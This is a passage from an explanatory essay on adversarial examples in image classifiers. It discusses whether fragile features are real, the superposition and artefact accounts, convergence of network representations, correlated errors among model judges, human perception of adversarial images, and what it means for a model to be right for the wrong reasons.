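where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the copies' outputs for ordinary photographs of the two categories. A value near 1 means that the alteration affects the copies about as much as replacing a picture of a horse with a picture of a ship would. A value near 0 means that it hardly affects them.

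The share of bugs falls sharply as the allowed change grows. When Crawford and colleagues let each pixel value move by one brightness step out of 255, 64.3% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1. At three steps it was 39.6%, and at eight steps 0.2%. The smallest successful attacks, which people also find the most baffling, thus tend to exploit a single network, while larger ones mostly change features that the copies share.

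Two further results support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training to adversarial examples. The target label survived in 95.1% of ordinary examples but only 3.9% of those built by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% of which went back to the correct label. The second result comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that penalises a network if small changes to its weights greatly increase its error. It cut the share of bugs at one brightness step from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average size of the change needed to move shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that size to 1.61. Sharpness-aware minimisation therefore reduced one weakness without changing the other, which is good evidence that the two are separate.

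Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and that the measure may fail where training runs differ a lot. They also infer more than it measures. The copies have the same design and training procedure as the attacked network, so a weakness common to all ResNet-50s would count as a feature of the data.

### Four ways of learning from the same images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, varied how networks learn. Ordinary classifiers learn from labelled pictures (*supervised learning*), but other networks learn from pictures alone. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs for differently altered versions of one picture; in masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches; and a diffusion model learns to remove noise added to pictures. To see what such a network has learned,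 researchers keep it fixed and train a simple linear classifier on its internal outputs.

Li and colleagues prepared one set of images with robust features and another with fragile ones, following the 2019 procedure. Let U(g, T) be the test accuracy when a network learns by method T from images that contain only the features g, and U(T) the accuracy when it learns by the same method from the original photographs. Their *cross-paradigm relative usefulness* is the worst ratio over the four methods:

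min over T of U(g, T) / U(T)

A score of 1 would mean that g is as good as the full photographs for every method.

| Images | Robust features | Fragile features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The last figure may even be too high. Li and colleagues define the score as the lowest ratio, and they also report a ratio of 0.074 for contrastive learning on the same images. For supervised learning alone, the fragile features of Tiny-ImageNet had a ratio of 0.645. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" and that truly useful features should work for many ways of learning.

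Fragile features extracted from the other kinds of network showed the same pattern. Those from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when another contrastive network learned from them, but 18.7% in supervised learning and 10.1%, no better than guessing, in masked image modelling. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained in different ways. The separation is incomplete, though. Attacks aimed at the contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version of the attack lowered it to 33.2%.

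This is strong evidence that a network's training task affects which fragile features it learns, but much weaker evidence that the features are unreal. Only a tiny change in each image carries the useful information, and training a network to fill in missing patches strongly rewards learning the visible content but barely rewards encoding that change. If the network ignores the change, the linear classifier trained on top of it can score poorly even when the change predicts the label well.

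Li and colleagues support their stricter standard by comparing fragile features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training pictures so that a network associates it with a label. But a backdoor predicts the label only in pictures where someone has planted it, whereas the fragile features from supervised networks helped classify unaltered test photographs. A feature that only supervised classifiers learn can therefore still carry real information about the categories. The study does undermine the claim that any capable learner would find these features in the photographs.

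### More features than dimensions

The superposition account traces adversarial examples to overlapping features inside a network, and so places more of the cause in the network. It goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small artificial networks that became more vulnerable as they packed more features into each dimension. The paper is cautious about how much this explains in practice. The arithmetic resembles that of the many-pixel attack. If a hundred features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.1, the target's reading rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if the target were fully present.

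Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More overlap between features made these networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly, because nobody can measure or set the overlap in a real network. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to separate a network's activity into individual features. These worked better on adversarially trained classifiers, as one would expect if such classifiers have less overlap.

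Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how a network stores it. In their artificial task, the network must identify which of several categories has the most evidence. When the network had as many internal dimensions as categories, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change that altered its answer also altered the correct answer. Attacks succeeded when it had fewer dimensions, so the fragility in this task comes from compression in the network.

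The data still affect where the weaknesses lie. In this task, attacks rarely transferred between networks when the inputs varied independently, because each network arranged its features differently. They nearly always transferred when correlations linked all the categories. Networks can share a weakness because the data led them to the same arrangement, even though no fragile pattern exists in the data. The measure of Crawford and colleagues would count such a weakness as a feature of the data. A shared weakness does not by itself explain the fixed-label result, because training on it could help with untouched photographs only if it contained something predictive.

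Training on the robustified images of 2019 made the same kind of network less fragile, and in the artificial task, a network with more capacity was not fragile at all. Fragility can therefore depend on either the training data or the network. Once a feature is fixed, though, whether it predicts the labels of new photographs depends on the photographs.

It is still unclear how much of the fragility of real classifiers comes from overlap. Stevinson and colleagues compared the effects of attacks on vision transformers with the effects predicted from the overlap between categories. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they forced the ten categories through two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. In networks without such a bottleneck, it reached 0.79 when the researchers used strong weight decay, a common training technique that keeps connection strengths small and here led the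 networks to use fewer dimensions. They conclude that overlap is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

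## Processing artefacts and agreement among independent learners

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a fragile feature may be an *artefact*, a systematic pattern that arises when a method of processing interacts with the world. The dispute so far has treated such features only as real patterns in photographs or as accidents of a trained network. Unlike random noise, an artefact recurs and often predicts something, but it isn't a property of the object alone, because a different method might not produce it. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, but its shape and colour depend largely on the lens.

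### Overshoots, horns and checkerboards

Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up sine waves. Suppose the signal is a square wave, which stays at −1 for half of each cycle, jumps to +1 and stays there for the other half. The standard approximation with N sine waves is

(4/π) · [sin x + sin(3x)/3 + … + sin((2N − 1)x)/(2N − 1)]

When five sine waves are added to approximate a square wave that jumps from −1 to +1, the sum peaks at 1.18 just after the jump, an overshoot of about 9% of the jump's height. With 125 waves the peak is still 1.18, but it moves from a tenth of the way along the flat stretch to 1/250 of the way. This is the Gibbs phenomenon, and no finite number of waves removes it. The overshoot reliably indicates where the signal jumps but gives the wrong value there, since the real signal never exceeds 1.

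An artefact can become evidence once people understand it. If a train approaches at 34 metres per second while sounding a 400-hertz horn, a person near the track hears about 444 hertz, and the pitch drops as the train passes. A naive listener would conclude that the horn had changed. Someone who knows about the Doppler effect can work out the train's speed from the two frequencies, and weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate how fast a storm is approaching. The example fits Buckner's category only loosely, because the higher frequency reaches the ear and is not created by processing.

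The faint checkerboard patterns in realistic images from early generative networks are a closer match. These networks enlarge a small grid of numbers into an image by spreading each number over a patch of pixels. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, every second pixel receives two contributions and the rest receive one, which produces a checkerboard in two dimensions. Buckner recounts how Odena and colleagues traced the pattern to this step and reduced it by enlarging the image before filtering it.

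Nobody has yet explained the fragile features of image classifiers this completely. The superposition account would be the right kind of theory, since it derives some of these features from how a network compresses what it represents.

### Sorting features by origin and purpose

Buckner proposes sorting features in three steps. The first separates features that predict reliably from those that don't, which researchers already do by testing on new data. The second separates the predictive features that people can understand from those they can't. Among the features people can't understand, the third separates artefacts from patterns in the data that only non-human processing can detect. He recommends treating the artefacts with more suspicion until someone can explain them. He equates the distinction in the second step with the one between robust and non-robust features, although his own example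 of four-colour vision shows that the two differ.

The last step is the hardest, partly because the word "artefact" often implies something unwanted. Buckner points out that what is unwanted depends on the purpose. If a doctor uses a sum of sine waves to measure how often a heart beats, the overshoots help by marking the jumps in the signal. If the doctor uses the same sum to read the heart's voltage and set a pacemaker, the overshoots could cause a serious mistake. Likewise, photographers usually try to avoid lens flares, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film.

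Human perception also produces artefacts. When Buckner worked in Germany, he cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of view. During those years the arc perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, yet nobody would call it a feature of the forest. Ordinary colour vision raises a similar problem. In a famous photograph, the same dress looked blue to some people and gold to others because their visual systems corrected for different assumed lighting. John Locke thought that colours depend on the mind in a way that shapes and numbers do not, and Immanuel Kant questioned whether even shapes and numbers are independent of the mind.

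Calling a feature an artefact does not settle whether it is a good reason for a prediction. If the word covers anything that depends on how a perceiver processes the world, human colour vision is full of artefacts, and the term does not single out machines. The word may instead cover only unwanted products of processing, but then someone must show what goes wrong when people rely on a machine's feature before calling it an artefact. In practice, a fragile feature differs from a lens flare because photographers know when a flare will mislead them, and people lack that knowledge about the feature.

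Buckner also suggests testing a feature by intervening on it. Taking migraine medication removes the arc but doesn't change the forest, so the arc fails the test. If changing a pattern along a protein chain changed how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real. The test suits protein science better than photography, because editing a photo of a horse doesn't change the horse, whether the edited pixels show its ears or a fragile pattern.

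### Triangulation

Buckner also suggests borrowing a strategy from sociology called *triangulation*. Because no single kind of survey or interview is fully trustworthy, sociologists study the same question with several methods and trust an answer more if it keeps coming up. Researchers could similarly train many kinds of model on the same data and trust the features that most of them find.

Such agreement is stronger evidence when the methods don't share flaws. Suppose each method finds a certain pattern 90% of the time if it is really in the data, and 30% of the time, as an artefact, if it is not. One method finding the pattern then gives a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of its being real. If five methods with unrelated flaws all find it, the ratio is 3⁵, or 243, to 1. But if the five methods always succeed or fail together, the ratio is still only 3 to 1.

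Buckner recognises that to choose methods that differ in the right way, researchers must already know which design choices produce which features. Retraining the same network from new random weights, as Crawford and colleagues did, varies the method very little. Comparing different learning tasks, as Li and colleagues did, is a stricter test. Fragile features did badly on it, although a method can also miss a real pattern.

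### Do networks converge?

If all capable learners ended up with the same features, their agreement might look like a sign of truth. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Huh and colleagues compared networks by which inputs each one treats as similar. Using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision network and of its caption in a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that match. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weak ones did. But the agreement between language and vision only reached 0.16 out of a possible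 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

They expect convergence because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, and because larger networks are better at finding the best solution and tend to prefer simple ones. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations a and b tend to occur together. At their optimum, the similarity between the two representations equals, up to a constant,

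log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, and both kinds of network learn the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave things out. The caption "a horse in a field" fits thousands of photographs and would not change if every pixel shifted by two brightness steps. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a language model and a vision network to agree about fragile features.

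Later tests have weakened the evidence for convergence itself. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Using more numbers to represent each input can raise chance similarity, and having more layers gives researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated the chance level by shuffling the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger networks largely disappeared for measures that compare whole representations. It remained for measures that compare nearest neighbours, although the networks agreed only on which items were close, not on how close they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these measures differ both in scale and in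 what they compare, so the difference in their results is hard to interpret.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation of the surviving agreement. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so the networks might have picked the same neighbours for a car because the collection contained nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision network might pick cars in the same pose while a language model picks captions about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, which suggests that language and vision networks share broad categories but little fine detail. Recent language models did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

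Two vision networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. So networks that learn from the same kind of data agree on fine detail, but they are also the most likely to share artefacts.

Agreement between networks also gives little evidence of what their representations refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the *disjunction problem*, an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind about whether a state that is active for both horses and source tags stands for horses or for "horse or tag". A second network with the same correlations would match the first perfectly, but the match would not settle which of the two the state stands for. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have similar representations but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality.

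### Natural abstractions

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) offers a reason for convergence based on the physical world rather than on networks. He hypothesizes that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to describe what matters there. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions about its effect on other things. Wentworth proposes that people's ordinary concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and machines would learn approximately the same ones.

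The natural abstraction hypothesis could in principle separate good features from artefacts without referring to people, because it makes a feature's status depend on how widely its information matters. Wentworth hoped for an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment directly. Without one, researchers have to infer natural abstractions from agreement among learners, and learners can agree because they share flaws. A reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that even people, whose brains are nearly identical, form different abstractions in different cultures and academic fields. That is a problem for a strong version of the hypothesis, but it is compatible with agreement on basic concepts such as "tree".

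### Shared mistakes

Correct answers are a poor test of independence, because two accurate models must agree often. Researchers therefore look at mistakes. A common measure, *error consistency*, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, κ is 0.5.

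This measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead counts how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that also accounts for the models' confidence. Part of the trend may come from mistakes in the answer key,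 since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

Shared mistakes reduce the value of a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated how many independent judges they were worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost always have been right. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from one model family and 0.34 between families, so choosing models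 from different companies helps only somewhat.

Under Kohli's formula, five judges provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. If the same discount applied to the five methods in the earlier example, their agreement would favour a real pattern by about 9 to 1 instead of 243 to 1. This is only a rough guide, because the discount is based on language models' answers, not on the features that vision networks learn.

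Agreement among people should also be discounted. In Kohli's study, human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by the same formula, more than the models but still limited. In vision, *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's mistakes on distorted pictures are more like other people's than like almost any model's. People have similar eyes and brains, so when they all recognise a horse by its ears and legs, that is also agreement among similar learners.

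## What people can perceive of the features networks use

Calling these features non-human assumes that people cannot see them, or at least do not respond to them. Since 2018, researchers have tested this by showing people images that fool networks and counting their answers.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original photograph. They do so because no adversarial example could fool people if, by definition, it had to leave their answers unchanged.

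### Brief glimpses and subtle changes

Elsayed and colleagues added a filter to each of ten networks to imitate the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze, then computed changes to pictures that fooled all ten networks at once. They changed each pixel value by at most 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People can see changes of this size, but with time to look they still recognise what the picture shows. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

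Any change of this size makes a picture harder to read, so the researchers also tested the same changes turned upside down. Most people made more mistakes with the upright version: 22 of 35 with pets, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with vegetables. In another test, neither answer was right. People sorting cats from dogs, for example, might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" by up to 40 steps. For all three groups of pictures, people chose the targeted answer more often than the 50% expected by chance.

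The effect is small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, in which the error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright changes than with flipped ones. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with upright changes and 8.9% with flipped ones. The researchers accept that upright changes may cause part of the effect by covering useful parts of the animal.

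Their main experiments avoided this problem by using smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. If the photograph showed an omelette, one copy might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose which copy looked more like a cat and, in other rounds, which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper copy could not produce opposite answers to the two questions.

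Across all sizes of change combined, people's choices followed the attack about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of two steps per pixel, people followed it 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to compute the changes. The changes in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled images were about this size. People are therefore slightly sensitive to such small changes, but the two-point effect appears only when the rest of the picture doesn't help them answer the question.

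### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a network had labelled images. Seven of the eight experiments had 200 participants each, and the last had 400. Many of the images were synthetic patterns that a network labelled as familiar objects, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". In one experiment, people answered "What is this?" instead of guessing the network's label, and they agreed with the network about as often.

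Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people beat chance, which was often around 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this hides how often people disagreed with the network. With 48 labels to choose from, someone who matched the network on two images out of 48 counted as agreeing with it, and by this method even blindfolded participants would show 45% agreement. They recalculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed:

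| Images | Part altered | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns, with a random other label | Whole image is artificial | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns, with the network's second choice | Whole image is artificial | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns, with all labels | Whole image is artificial | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | Whole image is artificial | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
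| Handwritten digits | Up to 14% of pixels | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in a corner | As little as 2% of pixels | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects | Surface texture | 2 | 60% | 50% |

Agreement also depended on which wrong answers were available. The network labelled one image, a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano". When Dujmović and colleagues offered alternatives that also suit an orange curve ("lighter", "missile" and "table lamp"), people had little reason to prefer "volcano". For ten images with similarly suitable alternatives, 100 people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. Another 100 people, who saw random alternatives, chose it 49.8% of the time. People apparently used colour and rough shape to rule out unsuitable labels, whereas the network gave its label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 labels available.

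Dujmović and colleagues also made new images of coloured static that a network classified confidently. When people had to pick which of three images matched a given label, they did no better than chance on any image. In another test, the researchers used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternatives were plausible, two networks chosen at random agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

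Zhou and Firestone offer another reason why the networks' labels seem so strange. People distinguish between what something looks like and what it appears to be. For example, they can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A standard classifier can't express this distinction because it must output whichever of its labels fits best, so "bagel" may be a reasonable answer for an orange-yellow blob. This explains some of the synthetic patterns well, but not the static in which people found no resemblance.

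Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda image that a network labelled "gibbon". They attribute this to the limits of human eyes and computer screens, because the change may be too small to alter a displayed pixel. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity cannot be the main difference between people and networks, since some attacks succeed by changing an object's colour or pose, which people can easily see. Both explanations can be right because they apply to different attacks.

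### Small changes that people do see

The experiments so far used changes computed mainly with ordinarily trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared these with changes computed with adversarially trained networks. They showed pictures to a total of 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to pick one of nine animal categories for each picture.

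Their main results are for changes of size 30, measured in the same way as the attacks of size 0.5 in the 2019 experiments. By this measure, two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. A change of size 30 spread evenly over these images shifts each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps.

Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes of size 30 had almost no effect on people when computed with an ordinary network. When the changes were computed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no such effect. Changes still had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected a second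 adversarially trained network.

Whether these pictures fool anyone is debatable. If most people call an altered photograph of a dog a bird, it may simply have become a picture of a bird, and there is no real animal to check it against. Still, the experiment shows that the visible features people rely on are themselves fragile when the bound is 30. It also shows that adversarial training makes a network depend on features that matter to people, since the same search with an ordinary network found changes of equal size that people ignored.

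### Images that match only for the network

Adversarial examples reveal differences that affect a network's responses but not people's. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for differences that affect people's responses but not a network's. They started with random noise and adjusted it, without limiting how much it could change, until it produced nearly the same activity as a natural photograph at a chosen stage of the network. They call the result a *model metamer*, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

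A metamer from a late stage keeps what the network retains about the photograph at that stage, so a person who sees as the network does should recognise the object. In a test with 16 categories, where chance is about 6%, 22 people did well on metamers from early stages but fell to near chance on those from the last stages of five networks. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. Another 21 people did similarly badly with five networks trained on larger image collections. Changing the networks' training and design made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

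Metamers that people could not recognise also tended to be unrecognisable to other networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch between networks and people is specific to individual networks. In that respect, it resembles Crawford and colleagues' adversarial bugs more than the features that many networks share.

### Texture, shape and the parts that matter

People and networks can also detect the same feature but give it different weight. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 about 22%. Newer networks choose the shape more often, but still far less often than people. Veerabadran and colleagues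 measured 41.7% for an accurate convolutional network and 46.9% for an equally accurate one based on self-attention, the mechanism behind vision transformers. When they used each network to alter photographs toward a target class, people tended to find the self-attention network's versions more like the target.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the parts of photographs that people and networks use to recognise objects. Players of an online game had marked the parts of nearly 200,000 photographs that they thought mattered most for recognising the object. The researchers correlated these maps with heatmaps from 84 networks and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from one half of the players and maps from the other half.

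DenseNet121 scored highest on this scale, at 38%. ConvNext, the most accurate network, classified 85.8% of test images correctly but scored only 22%. Half of the networks did no better than a single average of all the human maps, which gives most weight to the centre of every picture regardless of its content. Heatmaps are uncertain evidence, but the trade-off also appeared in a test that did not use players' maps for comparison. In that test, 199 people sorted pictures into animals and non-animals within 550 milliseconds, with only some of the important pixels visible.

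More accurate networks do not have to be less like people. Fel and colleagues added a term to training that penalises a network when its heatmap differs from the human one. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the network minimises

λ · Σᵢ ‖Nᵢ − Hᵢ‖ + classification error

where Nᵢ and Hᵢ are the network's and the players' maps at several levels of blur, rescaled so that only above-average regions count, and λ sets how much the match matters. Networks of several designs became both more accurate and more similar to people than the same designs trained only to classify.

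Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same reversal in monkeys' brains. As networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, their internal activity became better at predicting the responses of neurons in a visual area, accounting for about half of the variation. Beyond that, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better than human accuracy, predicted them no better than a small network from 2019. The heatmaps most like people's came from an adversarially trained network, which fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues.

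Linsley and colleagues report that vision transformers often rely on backgrounds and watermarks, much as the horse classifier relied on a source tag. Training on human maps reduced this reliance and improved predictions of the monkeys' neural activity. The evidence for a reversal comes largely from one group of researchers. Comparisons of mistakes are more encouraging, since accurate networks have often made more human-like errors than weak ones. Still, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, described earlier, suggests that higher accuracy alone has not closed the gap.

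### Four meanings of "non-human"

A feature can be non-human because it is *unseen*. The panda's faint pattern may not appear on the screen, and people saw nothing meaningful in the new static images although every dot was visible. Other features are *seen weakly*, like the two-step changes that moved people's choices from 50% to 52%. People can point to texture, backgrounds and watermarks but usually name the object by its shape, so these features are *seen but unused*.

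Some features are *learnable*: people miss them until someone shows them what to look for. Eye doctors did not know that a person's sex could be predicted from a photograph of the retina until neural networks did it. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues reported a network that, given photographs of one man's retina and one woman's, would correctly identify which was which about 97% of the time.

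Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used heatmaps from a network that predicts sex from retinal photographs to list 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Tests on new photographs confirmed five, including longer and more branched blood vessels in men. After training on these differences, 26 ophthalmologists who had been guessing at chance level did much better. The network may also use other cues, so the doctors may not have learned its method. Chess grandmasters have also learned ideas from a machine.

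There is much less evidence that people can learn to read adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone found that people improved over eight trials with coloured static, but the same eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so some of the improvement may have come from ruling out images already chosen. Buckner mentions specialised training and augmented-reality headsets as ways people might come to grasp fragile features. The experiments with altered photographs gave people brief practice at most, so people may still be able to learn to see the features they missed.

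## What it means to call a model's reason wrong

When Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial vulnerability a human phenomenon, they raised a suspicion about the whole idea of being right for the wrong reasons. Perhaps "wrong" only means "not ours". Set out in steps, this charge of anthropocentrism is:

1. The feature predicts the correct label on new data.
2. Predicting the label was the task.
3. The only remaining complaint is that people do not use the feature.
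4. So anyone who calls the feature a wrong reason is applying a human standard.

### Testing the premises

Whether a feature predicts on new data depends on where the data come from. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps showed that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals placed the token slightly differently, so it helped the network estimate how common pneumonia was among the patients. This works on new X-rays from the same hospitals but could mislead elsewhere. Bell and Wang observe that researchers who want features to generalise rarely specify to which conditions, and that no feature can generalise to all of them. The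 first premise is therefore incomplete unless it names the conditions. The evidence that the fragile features of CIFAR-10 predict on new data comes from photographs much like those used in training.

Prediction is also often only part of the task. Buckner points out that scientists predict the shapes of proteins partly to develop drugs, which requires knowing what would happen if they changed something. The metal token helps to predict pneumonia, but moving it would not treat the disease. The second premise does hold for a photo-labelling competition.

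The third premise is a claim about what critics object to. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded what each paper treated as the fault, sometimes more than one. In 44% of the papers, the fault was that the correlation would not generalise, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, and in 28% that it was harmful. The least common fault, at 18%, was that people would not use the correlation. Bell and Wang nevertheless think that the other objections also reflect researchers' expectations, and conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". That conclusion goes too far, because although people decide which hospitals matter to them, their expectations do not affect whether the token predicts pneumonia there.

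### Four complaints

"Wrong reason" can mean that the feature does not support the answer at all. In Nakkiran's task with black and white images, the tiny changes that altered the network's answer carried no information about the correct label. This meaning depends on how the feature relates to the label, not on anything about people. It cannot apply to a useful feature, which by definition correlates with the label.

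Calling a model's reason wrong can also mean that the feature supports the answer only in the data at hand, as with the metal token and the source tag on horse photographs. In this sense, people matter only because they choose where to use the model. The feature that would work better there need not be one they use or can even see.

Someone else may object that the feature is not what makes the answer true. A patient has pneumonia because of an inflamed lung, not because of a piece of metal. On this view, people matter only if they help determine what makes the answer true, as they do for some labels.

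The last complaint is that nobody can check the feature. It concerns what people can find out, rather than how they would do the task. Once heatmaps had revealed the token, anyone could see why it might fail at another hospital. Nobody can yet see why a fragile pattern spread over a whole photograph might fail, and a good test score does not show when it will. But a better tool for inspecting models could remove this complaint without changing the model, so the complaint is a reason for caution, not evidence that the feature is bad.

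The remaining category in Bell and Wang's count is harm, which a feature can cause even when it supports the prediction. Many minority groups are frequent targets of abuse online, so a mention of such a group is evidence that a comment is abusive. A filter that relies on this evidence will also remove harmless comments in which people mention their own identity, which is unfair to them.

None of the four complaints requires a model to use the same features as people. The charge of anthropocentrism therefore holds only against someone who rejects a feature merely because it is strange.

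### Labels that people settle

Critics can also accept that they apply a human standard and argue that the task already contains it. Many labels are human kinds, categories whose boundaries depend partly on how people classify things. Whether a picture *shows* a cat, unlike whether an animal is one, depends on whether people count drawings, toys or a tail at the edge of the frame. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a fish, with the label "tench". ImageNet's 1,000 categories include "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts towards the label, although nothing in the picture makes it more important than the person holding it.

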